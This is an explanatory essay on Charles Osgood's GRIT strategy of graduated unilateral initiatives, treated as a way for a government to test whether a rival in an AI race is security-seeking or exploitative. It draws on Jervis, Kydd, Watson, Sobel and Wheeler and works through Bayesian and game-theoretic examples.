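# Graduated reciprocal initiatives as a test of a rival's AI intentions

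## What did Charles Osgood propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for winding down a conflict between two armed rivals. The American psychologist Charles Osgood (1916–1991) devised it for the United States and the Soviet Union. One side takes a small conciliatory step without a prior agreement, announcing it beforehand and inviting the other side to respond. If the other side reciprocates, the first can make its next step larger. Osgood's institute at the University of Illinois issued the report *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* in 1960, and his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* followed in 1962.

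Each such step is an initiative, and a conciliatory response to it is reciprocation. Osgood wanted initiatives to convince Moscow that Washington meant well. A government might also use them to find out what its rival wants, which Washington and Beijing would both like to know about each other as they compete over advanced AI. But Osgood did not design his rules for that purpose, and some of them make a rival's intentions harder to learn.

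### Fear and ambition look alike from outside

A government that sees a rival arming usually cannot tell whether the rival is driven by fear or ambition. Its own precautions then make things worse, because the rival cannot tell what motivates them either. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined it as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. States seldom have an equivalent of window bars, which protect a household without threatening its neighbors.

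Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed Germany already was to the British navy. He also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It argued that if both Britain and Russia built a line, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, and that if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum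 recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country might build.

MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares two standard diagnoses of a rivalry like this. In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, believing this will improve its behaviour. The target becomes frightened or angry, and more belligerent. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two countries with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, one state makes concessions, believing they will satisfy its rival. The rival concludes that its threats worked and asks for more. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the rival dismisses the warning and goes too far.

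Conciliation is the cure in the spiral model but the cause of the trouble in the deterrence model, and the reverse is true of threats. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, quoted in Spangler's *Force and Accommodation in World Politics* (1991), called the choice between firmness and conciliation a "perennial and central dilemma" of international relations.

Governments have erred in both directions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate hearing that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. An official who reasons like that will take every Soviet objection as proof of Soviet aggression, whatever its cause. The British made the opposite error in the 1930s, when they supposed that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate.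 Their policy, which Jervis describes as well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, "helped destroy Europe."

A spiral can also develop without anyone being confused. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes spirals in which a state knowingly takes security measures that endanger others, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (2011) treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. A few friendly acts might correct a distorted picture of the enemy, but if both sides see the danger accurately, those acts have to come with some real reduction in what each could do to the other.

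### Rival type

Which diagnosis fits depends on the rival's underlying aims, called the rival type, which the first mover cannot observe directly. A security-seeking rival would accept mutual restraint if it believed the other side would keep to it. An exploitative rival would use the other side's restraint to get ahead.

Jervis compares the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, two games that have the same four outcomes but differ in how players rank them. The Stag Hunt ranking fits a security-seeking rival, and the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking fits an exploitative one. In the table, 4 is the rival's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

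| Outcome | Security-seeking rival | Exploitative rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 4 | 3 |
| The rival arms, the first mover holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both sides arm | 2 | 2 |
| The rival holds back, the first mover arms | 1 | 1 |

If the ranks are treated as payoffs and *p* is the rival's estimate of the chance that the first mover will hold back, a security-seeking rival expects a payoff of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from arming, so it prefers restraint once *p* passes one half. An exploitative rival expects 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from restraint and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from arming, so arming is better by 1 whatever *p* is. Reassurance is an attempt to raise *p*, and in this simple version it can change only the security-seeking rival's behaviour.

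The rival's choice depends heavily on the payoff in the bottom row of the table. If holding back while the other side arms were worth −6 to a security-seeking rival instead of 1, the rival would need to be almost 90 percent sure that the first mover would hold back before doing the same. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. The numbers are illustrative and cover a single round. When players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, cooperation is possible even in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

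A rival's type is hard to infer from its conduct. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile acts, and that if behaviour alone showed which was at work, states would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. He directs historians to the archives instead. Western leaders took North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand, but it now seems clear that he approved the attack only because he was convinced the United States would not resist.

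The two types are also a simplification. Jervis notes that few states are wholly satisfied with what they have, and most will try to improve their position when they can do so easily and safely. A state's aims can also change when its leaders do. The hardest case for any conciliatory strategy is a rival that wants only security but that nobody can reassure. Jervis doubts that any reasonable American step would have made Stalin feel safe, partly because Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. He argues that conciliating such a state can be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive.

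In AI, a rival's type depends on whether it would match the other side's restraint or use the time to pull ahead. Suppose one government postponed its largest training runs for three months. A security-seeking rival would also slow down if it could verify the delay, while an exploitative rival would keep training. Before the delay, the two might look identical because both would be buying chips, building data centres and guarding their research, the first to avoid falling behind and the second to get ahead. The rival may also be a company, or a government whose ministries disagree, in which case it may not have a single type.

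### Osgood's rules

Osgood firmly held the spiral view. He told Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, that every move in the Cold War produced a military reaction and a psychological "mirror image", according to the campus report *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He thought each side's belligerence confirmed the other's idea of it as a bogeyman, which made disarmament talks look futile. But he hoped that two powers so quick to answer hostile moves might also answer friendly ones.

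Osgood later explained the mechanism in more detail in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983). He argued that people in a conflict divide the world into a noble "we" and a villainous "they", and then judge the same act as acceptable or wicked depending on who does it. Stress makes this worse, since anxious people fall back on their strongest habits when they most need a new idea. In what he called calculated escalation, one side acts without waiting for agreement, the steps are graduated, each step pushes the opponent to respond, and tension rises. Osgood proposed keeping the first three features but choosing steps that would lower tension.

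The 1983 article gives ten rules, in this order:

1. Keep the ability to answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable retaliation. Osgood saw the deterrent as a "security base" from which a state could afford limited risks, and he wanted no more of it than deterrence required.
2. Keep enough conventional force to meet conventional aggression at its own level. The two sides need rough parity where they confront each other, but they can balance at a lower level. Start in the calmest regions and work towards the tense ones.
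3. Fit the risk of each step to the rival's answers so far. After a genuine reply of suitable size, take a larger step. Without one, continue with steps of about the same risk.
4. Vary the field and the place. Repeated cuts in one kind of weapon would weaken the first mover there, and would also crowd the rival by leaving it few ways to answer.
5. Make the intent to reduce tension unmistakable, and do not mix conciliation with threats. Osgood thought each destroyed the credibility of the other.
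6. Announce each step some time ahead and present it as part of a deliberate policy. Do not open with something large and sudden, which the rival could take for a loss of confidence.
7. Invite a reply explicitly, but leave its form open. An exact specification sounds like a demand, and a demand implies retaliation if the rival refuses.
8. Carry out every announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
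9. Keep going for a considerable period, even with no reply at all. Osgood compared this to pounding steadily on a nail, and admitted that it raised the hackles of most military men.
10. Choose steps that are hard to misread and easy to verify.

Much of this goes back to the 1962 book. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from it. Five cover risk graduated by the rival's response, variety, sincerity, public announcement with an invitation to reply, and persistence. The sixth, which is not among the ten, is that the rival should be unable to predict the field, place or timing of an initiative until it is announced. Presumably Osgood did not want the rival to prepare a dismissal or bargain over a step before it happened. The arms-control specialist Sarah Bidgood notes that Osgood's 1980 article, which also listed ten criteria, put much more weight on protecting the first mover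 if the other side defects. The 1983 list has the same emphasis. Its first four rules come under the heading of maintaining security, before any rules on how to get a reply.

Those security rules make the rest possible. Jervis explains in general terms that a state that can survive being cheated does not have to decide at the same moment as its rival, but can move and then wait to see what the rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea, so it could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent and stop an aggressor after he had shown his intentions. Austria could not wait, because it had strong neighbours on every side. Osgood wanted a government to have Britain's kind of security before it made any concession, and then to make only concessions too small to remove that security. He answered the charge of recklessness by saying that every nuclear policy carried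 risk, and that with GRIT the risk "comes in small packages".

Under rules 3 and 9 together, the first mover keeps taking steps when the rival fails to answer, but the steps stop growing. The rules are much less clear about what it should do when the rival takes advantage of a step. Osgood required the first mover to keep the means for a graded response, and so expected some firmness, but none of the ten rules states how much exploitation should end the series. Other unilateral schemes were more definite. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, describes a related idea, the unilateral arms limitation system, in which a state limits its own forces and often declares publicly what it will do if anyone takes advantage.

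### A reply, a silence and an encroachment

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, share a long land border, and A decides to try GRIT. A keeps its missiles in place. In January it announces that on 1 March it will withdraw one tank battalion from the quietest stretch of the border as part of a policy of lowering tension. It adds that B may send observers and that it would welcome a step from B in any field. A withdraws the battalion on schedule, and in April B stops jamming A's radio broadcasts. Under rule 7 this counts as a response even though it has nothing to do with tanks, and under rule 3 A may now try something larger.

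A picks a different field and a different place, and announces that it will close a small air base on an ally's territory in July. B makes no comment. July comes and A closes the base anyway, because rule 8 ties it to its own announcement and not to B's conduct. By September B has still done nothing. A neither enlarges the next step nor cancels the programme. It looks for a third step of about the same risk as the air base, and settles on sharing some of its early-warning radar data with B, starting in December. (Osgood had suggested something similar at Harvard: turning the American warning system into a two-way one, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.)

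In November B moves a company of soldiers onto a disputed strip of land near where the battalion used to be. A still has the forces to respond, and rule 2 is meant for this case. A sends the battalion back, says that it will leave again when B's soldiers do, and does not raise the alert anywhere else. Whether to go ahead with the radar data is harder to decide. Under rule 8 A should carry on, and in the 1962 version the first mover should persist regardless of tension-increasing events elsewhere. A government with an opposition party and a press might find that impossible. Rule 5 adds another difficulty. B could take the returning tanks as the end of the whole policy, so A has to keep its reply narrow enough that a reasonable observer would not. If B takes a second strip and then a third, A has to rely on its own judgement. It would be sensible for A to decide when it would stop before making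 the first announcement.

### Appeasement, tit-for-tat and treaties

A's conduct looks enough like appeasement that a critic could reasonably object to it. In the deterrence model, appeasement is harmful because the rival concludes that its own pressure produced the concession. Osgood's rules are meant to prevent that conclusion. Following them, A made its first move when B had demanded nothing, explained its reasons publicly, and kept its deterrent visible. Osgood also ruled out a large opening move because it might tempt the opponent into "even more aggressive actions."

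The difference between GRIT and appeasement depends partly on the rival, and the first mover does not know which kind of rival it has. The handout from MIT OpenCourseWare lists conditions that make concessions dangerous. The first is that the other state is an aggressor and knows it. Such a state assumes that everyone else knows it too, so it takes any concession for weakness, even a carefully announced one. Concessions are also riskier when the rival is strong, and when they add up, each making the rival's next demand easier to enforce. Osgood's variety rule helps with that last danger inside any one field, but it does not stop a patient rival from collecting small gains across many fields.

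The strategy closest to GRIT is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's last move. A tit-for-tat player treats silence as a failure to cooperate and responds in kind. In A's place, it would have kept the air base open once it saw B ignoring the offer, or at the latest would have taken back the next step. Under GRIT, the first mover tolerates the silence and also announces its intentions. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, turned both strategies into fixed programmes for a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Their GRIT programme included a general statement of intent, an announcement before particular choices and some retaliation against exploitation, while their tit-for-tat programme only reacted to the other player's moves. The retaliation shows that researchers who wanted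 to run GRIT had to decide how firm it should be, which Osgood had left vague.

GRIT also differs from the ordinary diplomatic practice of combining inducements with threats. Spangler admires nineteenth-century statesmen such as Castlereagh and Bismarck for blending the two. Osgood thought this was self-defeating, because a person who feels threatened cannot respond to a promise at the same time. The two positions may be closer in practice than they sound, since Osgood's first two rules keep a very large threat in the background, although he wanted it to stay there.

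In negotiated arms control, the two sides first agree on what each will do, and then do it. GRIT requires no agreed text, so the sides need not argue over whether a radar is worth an air base, and they can move at different times and in different fields. Osgood wrote in 1962 that GRIT was "more like courtship than marriage". He had little respect for the treaties of the following decade, and described the SALT agreements, which set limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles, as agreements to increase nuclear capabilities on both sides. Unlike a treaty, however, an initiative creates no obligation, so B broke no promise when it ignored the closing of the air base.

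GRIT differs from unilateral disarmament, although the two shared supporters and critics. Horowitz defines unilateral disarmament as one side's total and rapid dismantling of at least its nuclear arsenal, whatever the other side does. An initiative is far smaller, and he considers it genuine only if it comes with no demand for reciprocal action. Horowitz sympathized with the idea but thought it relied too much on psychology. He doubted that anyone had evidence for the change of outlook it required, and he regarded the Cold War as a matter of national interests rather than wills. He also expected resistance at home, for instance from workers whose jobs depended on military production. If he was right about interests, an American president could have fully convinced Moscow of his good faith and still received no worthwhile response.

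### Showing good faith and testing the rival's

At Harvard in 1961, Osgood spoke of steps that would "prove peaceful intentions", meaning American intentions. An initiative used this way is a signal. It succeeds if the rival watches the first mover's conduct and ends up with a more accurate belief about the first mover. A probe is an initiative that the first mover chooses because the two types of rival are likely to respond to it differently, so the first mover watches the rival's response. If the rival responds with outright exploitation, the step has failed as a signal, but it may be a great success as a probe if the first mover lost little and only one type of rival would have attempted that exploitation.

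Osgood's rules serve the first purpose better than the second. He told the first mover to accept reciprocation in any form, which makes it easy for both a nervous rival and a cynical one to answer. He wanted public announcements partly so that world opinion would press the rival to reply, but the stronger that pressure, the less the first mover can learn from a reply about what the rival would have done without it. The persistence rule has the first mover continue even if the rival doesn't respond, so a rival that wants more concessions can get them without reciprocating, at least at their current size. The verification rule mainly concerns whether the rival can check the first mover's step, but a probe also requires that the first mover be able to check the rival's answer.

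A deeper mismatch is that Osgood expected the process to change the rival, whereas a test is meant to show what the rival is already like. He held that nothing softens an opponent in a conflict as much as "his own, voluntary act of reciprocating." A rival that reciprocates after a year of friendly gestures may therefore have been security-seeking from the start or may have become so along the way. The distinction hardly matters to a peacemaker, but it matters to a government deciding whether the rival would have behaved well without the gestures, or will behave well when much more is at stake. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states whom Bidgood quotes, makes the related objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that actors who proved trustworthy on small matters will stay so as the stakes and the temptation grow.

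Country A's year shows the gap between the two purposes. By December, A has withdrawn a battalion and closed a base on the announced dates, and has answered an incursion without widening it. B now has good evidence about A, but A's evidence about B is weaker. B stopped jamming radio broadcasts, but an exploitative rival could have done so just as easily to pass for a security-seeking one, a tactic known as mimicry. Another of B's responses was silence, which might mean contempt, suspicion or a quarrel inside its government. The soldiers B sent to the disputed strip are the most informative of the three responses, but a frightened neighbour might also have sent them to hold ground it expected to lose.

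## How much can a small step reveal about a rival?

When country B stopped jamming country A's radio broadcasts, A's government had some reason to think better of B. To work out how much better, it would have to compare the chance that a security-seeking B would have responded this way with the chance that an exploitative B would have. If the two chances are equal, the end of the jamming is no evidence about B's aims.

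### From a reply to a belief

Let *q* be the chance that a security-seeking rival reciprocates an initiative, and *m* the chance that an exploitative rival does (*m* for mimicry). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds, here the chance that the rival is security-seeking divided by the chance that it is exploitative:

- odds after reciprocation = prior odds × *q* / *m*
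- odds after silence = prior odds × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *m*)

Suppose A is 40 percent confident that B is security-seeking, so the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. A thinks that a security-seeking B would reciprocate seven times in ten and an exploitative B five times in ten. Reciprocation multiplies the odds by 1.4, to 0.93, and raises A's confidence to about 48 percent. Failure to reciprocate multiplies them by 0.6, to 0.40, and lowers A's confidence to about 29 percent, so neither result would settle an argument in A's cabinet.

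If an exploitative B would reciprocate only one time in ten, the same reply is much stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds by seven and raises A's confidence to about 82 percent, while silence lowers it to about 18 percent. The table varies only *m*, keeping the 40 percent prior and *q* = 0.7.

| *m* | Belief after reciprocation | Belief after silence | Chance that B reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|
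| 0.7 | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 29% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 34% |

The last column shows that B reciprocates less often when the initiative is more informative, so a government that judged its programme by the number of replies would choose the least informative initiatives. That might have suited Osgood, who wanted replies for the effect that replying has on the rival, but it would be a mistake for a government running a test. A government also cannot expect a probe to reassure it on average, because in every row A's two possible beliefs, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, average 40 percent. A good probe changes A's belief a lot, but A cannot know beforehand in which direction.

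Silence is weak evidence throughout the table, because a security-seeking B stays silent three times in ten. Even if exploitative rivals never reciprocated, silence would leave A about 17 percent confident that B is security-seeking. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, separate three sources of conflict that would all lower *q*. B may be unsure what A wants, may have observed A's step incorrectly, or may be wrong about what A believes about B. In the last case, B might ignore the closing of A's air base because it assumes A has already decided B is an enemy.

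The formula also treats every failure to reciprocate alike, which can hide the best evidence. B could ignore A's withdrawal of a battalion, but it could also move soldiers onto the disputed strip. If *q* stays at 0.7 and *m* at 0.5, a security-seeking B might ignore the step 25 percent of the time and encroach 5 percent of the time, while an exploitative B might ignore it 20 percent of the time and encroach 30 percent. An encroachment then divides the odds by six and leaves A only 10 percent confident that B is security-seeking. If B ignores the step, the odds are multiplied by 1.25 and A is about 45 percent confident, slightly more than before, because B passed up a chance to take something. An initiative that gives the rival something to exploit can be informative even when friendly replies are easy for the rival to make.

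All this assumes that A can tell whether B reciprocated. If A misreads B's response one time in five, mistaking reciprocation for its absence or the reverse, the 82 percent in the bottom row of the table drops to 61 percent, the same as A would get from perfect observation of a rival with *m* = 0.3. Misreading would be a particular risk if B responded by promising to leave computer chips idle and A had no inspectors on site.

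Many small replies add up to one large one if each is independent of the last. With *q*/*m* at 1.4, eight independent reciprocations in a row would raise A's confidence from 40 to above 90 percent. But an exploitative rival's replies are not independent if it has decided on a policy. Suppose *m* is 0.5 because half of all exploitative rivals would mimic every small step and the other half would mimic none. The first reciprocation rules out the half that never mimics. Every remaining exploitative rival is certain to reciprocate again, so no later reply can raise A's confidence any further.

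The United States had only one Soviet Union to deal with, so officials had to estimate *q* and *m* by judgment, and two who agreed on the prior could still disagree about these values. An official who believes that an exploitative Moscow would reciprocate as readily as a security-seeking one has set *m* equal to *q*, so reciprocation can't change his view of Moscow's intentions. He is right about some initiatives, and persuading him otherwise about a particular one requires explaining why an exploitative rival would lose too much by reciprocating.

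### When mimicry pays

An exploitative rival mimics when reciprocating costs it less than it expects to gain from a betrayal later on. Let *c* be the cost of the reply, *G* the gain from the betrayal, *n* the number of years until the opportunity comes, *δ* the rival's yearly discount factor (a value of 0.9 means that a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today), and *r* the amount by which the reply raises its chance of getting the opportunity. The rival mimics if

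*c* < *r* × *δ*ⁿ × *G*

Suppose the betrayal would be worth 100 to B in three years' time, *δ* is 0.9, and reciprocating now would add 0.5 to B's probability of being in a position to betray. The right-hand side is then about 36. B might lose only 2 on this scale if it stopped jamming a radio station, so an exploitative B would do it. But it might lose 50 if it scrapped the bridging equipment its army needs to cross the border river, because it was planning to cross. An exploitative B would refuse to do that, since the loss is greater than 36.

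A security-seeking B has no such plan, and the equipment might be worth only 10 to it. If it expects more than 10 from lasting restraint on both sides, it will scrap the bridges, while an exploitative B will not. A can tell the two types apart only if there is a reply that the security-seeking type would accept but that would make the exploitative type lose too much. Such a reply is a costly signal, an act that is informative because a state with other aims would lose too much by copying it. Burning a large sum of money would not separate the types, because both would lose the same amount and the exploitative one may well have more to gain from A's trust. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) lists acts that require different sacrifices from each type: reducing military investment, forgoing easy chances to expand, and investing mainly in defensive technology.

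A does not know B's patience, its plans or the exact value it puts on them, so *m* usually lies somewhere between 0 and 1. It is roughly A's estimate of the share of exploitative rivals it might be facing for whom the inequality would hold. Whatever increases *G* increases *m*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the extreme case of an AI advantage so valuable that an aggressive state would accept almost any loss while it bided its time.

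The first mover has some control over *r*, the amount by which a reply improves the rival's prospects. Osgood's third rule makes *r* high by rewarding a genuine reply with a larger step. In the model presented in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024), a state that answers cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility gives a hostile rival strong reasons to cooperate, so the rival's cooperation is poor evidence of good intentions. If the state reciprocates less, the cooperation it receives is more credible, but it gives up the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states. The article illustrates this tradeoff with British foreign policy before the First World War and applies it to relations between the United States and China. The loss of information may be acceptable, because real concessions, such as withdrawing tanks, are useful even when a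 hostile rival makes them only to look friendly.

Because Osgood's seventh rule leaves the form of the reply open, B also chooses how much to give up, and either type may pick the smallest concession that A will accept. A therefore has to consider how much B gives up in each reply, not just how often B replies. If B scraps its bridges when ending the jamming would have been enough to get the next step, A can learn a good deal from B's choice to give up more than it had to.

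Osgood's original purpose was for A to convince B of its good faith, which A does by making a sacrifice that an exploitative A would have refused to make. A test of B depends instead on how much B sacrifices in its reply. A can make a generous and convincing gesture and learn next to nothing about B when all B had to do in return was turn off a transmitter.

### Kydd's window

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in a 2000 article and in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, that there is always a step of the right size. The central result of the article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers returning cooperation to exploiting it.

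Yoder and Haynes give a full account of the model. Two states play two rounds, and each knows its own type but not the other's. In each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. After the first round they see what the other did, revise their beliefs and play again. The payoffs in the second round are:

| Outcome | Security-seeking state | Exploitative state |
|---|---|---|
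| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

First-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by *α*, the size of the first round relative to the second. Let *t* be the probability each state assigns to the other being security-seeking.

Suppose that in the first round all security-seeking states cooperate and all exploitative ones defect, which reveals each state's type before the second. This pattern lasts only if no exploitative state gains by mimicking a security-seeking one. A mimic loses *α* in the first round whichever type it meets, since it gets *α* instead of 2*α* from a cooperator and −*α* instead of 0 from a defector. If it has met a security-seeking state, it fools that state in the second round and gains 2, so its average gain is 2*t*. An exploitative state therefore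 does worse by mimicking when *α* is greater than 2*t*.

Security-seeking states must also be willing to cooperate. A security-seeking state that cooperates in the first round gains *α* if its rival is also security-seeking and loses *α* if its rival is exploitative. With probability *t*, it can also expect mutual cooperation worth 2 in the second round. It therefore cooperates when *α* is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), or at any *α* if *t* is at least one half. Because 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) is always larger than 2*t*, some values of *α* fall between the two limits at every level of trust above zero.

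| Chance that the other side is security-seeking | Smallest first round that deters mimicry | Largest first round that a security-seeking state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Kydd concludes, in a passage Yoder and Haynes quote from the book, that security seekers can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." This is because security seekers and exploitative states lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only an exploitative state gives up a gain by cooperating.

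The table is less encouraging about small steps. At 40 percent trust, the figure in the earlier example, the first round has to be at least four-fifths as important as the second. If it is less important than that, some or all exploitative states will cooperate too, hoping for a better opportunity next time. At 10 percent trust, a much smaller first round will do, but misjudging the stakes by a quarter is enough to miss the range in which the test works, and governments cannot measure a rival's stakes that precisely. If the stakes are above that range, even security-seeking states defect, so the test cannot distinguish them from exploitative ones.

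In the model, a low-stakes first round reveals nothing when trust is already high. A security-seeking state with *t* above one half is ready to cooperate in the second round whatever it learns in the first, so both types cooperate in the first. A similar problem may arise as GRIT succeeds. The reward for mimicry is 2*t*, where *t* is the mimic's own estimate of the chance that it is dealing with a security-seeking state, and Osgood's announcements and punctual concessions are meant to raise that estimate. If A's good conduct leaves B 90 percent sure of A, an exploitative B will go on mimicking until the stakes of its reply reach 1.8 times those of what comes next, so A will have made B's good faith harder to judge by showing its own. Yoder and Haynes give both sides the same starting belief for convenience, and report that Kydd's main results do not depend on this assumption.

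Offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst, call the search for the right size a "Goldilocks problem." They argue that frightened states find any meaningful concession too dangerous, and that hostile states will also make the safe ones. Kydd replies that there is a window of suitable sizes. His reply is logically strong, but a government still has to find a step within that window. The model also has another equilibrium, which Kydd sets aside as unrealistic, in which everyone defects in both rounds at every level of trust. Two security-seeking states can get stuck in it if each expects the other to defect.

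Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, security-seeking players made just under 60 percent of the cooperative moves in that round, and when it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 percent. If the two types were about equally common across the sessions, *q*/*m* was a little under 1.5 at the lowest stakes, where cooperation was only weak evidence of a player's type, and between five and six at the highest. Those ratios are not far from the 1.4 and 7 in country A's two examples.

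### Stakes that grow

Two rounds are a poor model of a policy that may run for years. With more rounds, an exploitative rival has to decide when to betray as well as whether to. The economist Joel Sobel studied a problem of this kind in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), where one party has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other party can establish its reliability only through actions, by repeatedly supplying accurate information or performing useful services. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave as a friend, and Sobel works out when it is in the enemy's interest to exploit the trust it has built.

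A double agent, for example, may give his handlers true reports for years so that they will believe the false report that matters. His record of true reports is evidence of loyalty only if some disloyal agents would have lied earlier. Similarly, if a rival has reciprocated five small steps but every exploitative rival would have done the same while waiting for something larger, then *m* was 1 on all five occasions and the record is not evidence of good intentions.

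Whether the enemy waits depends on how fast the stakes rise, and a first mover can partly control that. Suppose an exploitative B can betray one step only, because A stops the programme afterwards. Betraying a step of size *s* gains B *g* × *s*. If B reciprocates instead, it pays *k* × *s* now and can betray the next step, of size *s*′, for a gain worth *δ* × *g* × *s*′ today, where *δ* is now the discount from one step to the next. B does better to betray at once if

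*s*′/*s* < (1 + *k*/*g*)/*δ*

If *δ* is 0.9 and reciprocating a step loses B a quarter of what betrayal would gain, the right-hand side is about 1.39. If each step is less than 39 percent larger than the one before, an exploitative B gains nothing by waiting and betrays the first step. If each step is double the one before, B reciprocates every step except the last, which it betrays.

Increasing the steps gradually takes a long time, however. If each step is 35 percent larger than the last, A needs sixteen increases to get from a step of size 1 to one of size 100. At two steps a year, that takes eight years, compared with three and a half if each step doubles. Taking steps more often does not help much, because B then minds waiting for the next one less.

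The economist Joel Watson built the general theory of such relationships. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 1999) models a long partnership between two partners, each unsure of the other's type, who jointly set the stakes over time and separately decide whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, the partners generally start small and let the stakes grow. The types separate quickly, and good types can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. That last result matches the one Kydd reached for two rounds.

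How quickly the types separate seems to depend on whether the partners stick to their schedule. Watson's companion paper, *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), requires the arrangement to survive the partners' chances to renegotiate it. The partners still start small, but the types separate more slowly. GRIT is closer to this case, because its first mover decides on each step after seeing the reply to the last. After a few good replies, A will be tempted to skip ahead, and an exploitative B that expects this has a reason to give them.

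A first step can also be too small to reveal much. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) explain why, using a two-stage Prisoner's Dilemma whose players range from people who always cooperate to people who never do. Moving some of the stakes from the first stage to the second makes early cooperation safer and leaves more to gain from it later. If too much moves, so little is at stake in the first stage that cooperating then reveals little about whether a player will cooperate later. In an earlier experiment that they describe, pairs earned most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first stage. The best fraction will differ from one rivalry to another, but few of Osgood's opening gestures would have risked anything near a third of what was at stake in the Cold War.

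### Wheeler's objection

Bidgood quotes Nicholas Wheeler's objection to GRIT that a rival's good conduct may not last as the stakes rise. The models partly support this objection, since the enemy in Sobel's model is trustworthy when the stakes are small because larger stakes are coming.

Gradual increases are the best available reply. Watson, outlining his research, gave the example of treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. Countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly, because if one cheated, the result would be disastrous for the one that followed through. They proceed in phases instead, so a country that is cheated loses one phase, plus whatever it cannot take back from the earlier ones. Starting small can also induce a party that would not benefit from long-term cooperation to cheat early, revealing itself when it can do little harm. But gradualism cannot provide the assurance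 Wheeler wanted that the rival would stay trustworthy.

For that to work, A has to notice the cheating and stop, although Osgood's rules do not specify when to stop. The stakes must also rise smoothly, and A may not be able to arrange that. A technical breakthrough or a war involving a third country can suddenly give B more to gain from cheating than any step in A's programme, and an exploitative B could reciprocate every step while waiting for such an event.

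Wheeler's objection also covers a rival that is sincere at first and later changes. Patell and Guest point out that standard signalling models omit this case because they hold each state's type fixed. If B was security-seeking in March and a new government with other ambitions took over in September, B's replies in March were honest and A was right to believe them. No schedule of steps could have revealed the later betrayal in March, because nobody was planning it yet.

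Wheeler (2008) raises a more basic objection. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, Wheeler argues that Kydd's account, in which trust rests on rational self-interest, contradicts the idea of trust itself. A government running a probe can accept this, because it wants an accurate estimate of what B will do, whether or not that estimate counts as trust.

In the 2018 book *Trusting Enemies*, Wheeler proposes that leaders build trust by forming personal bonds. A leader who sees the other as a human being, and who understands that both may be acting from fear, can gain an intuition for whether the other's intent is peaceful. These conditions are hard to meet. Only one of Wheeler's three cases ended in bonded trust and agreement, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4*, a discussion of the book by several scholars. Van de Wetering's review of the book points out that this process also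 depends on whether the leaders interpret each other's signals correctly. An exploitative leader can be charming in person, and charm requires less sacrifice than scrapping bridges does.

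## What did Kennedy's 1963 steps achieve, and what did they show about Soviet intentions?

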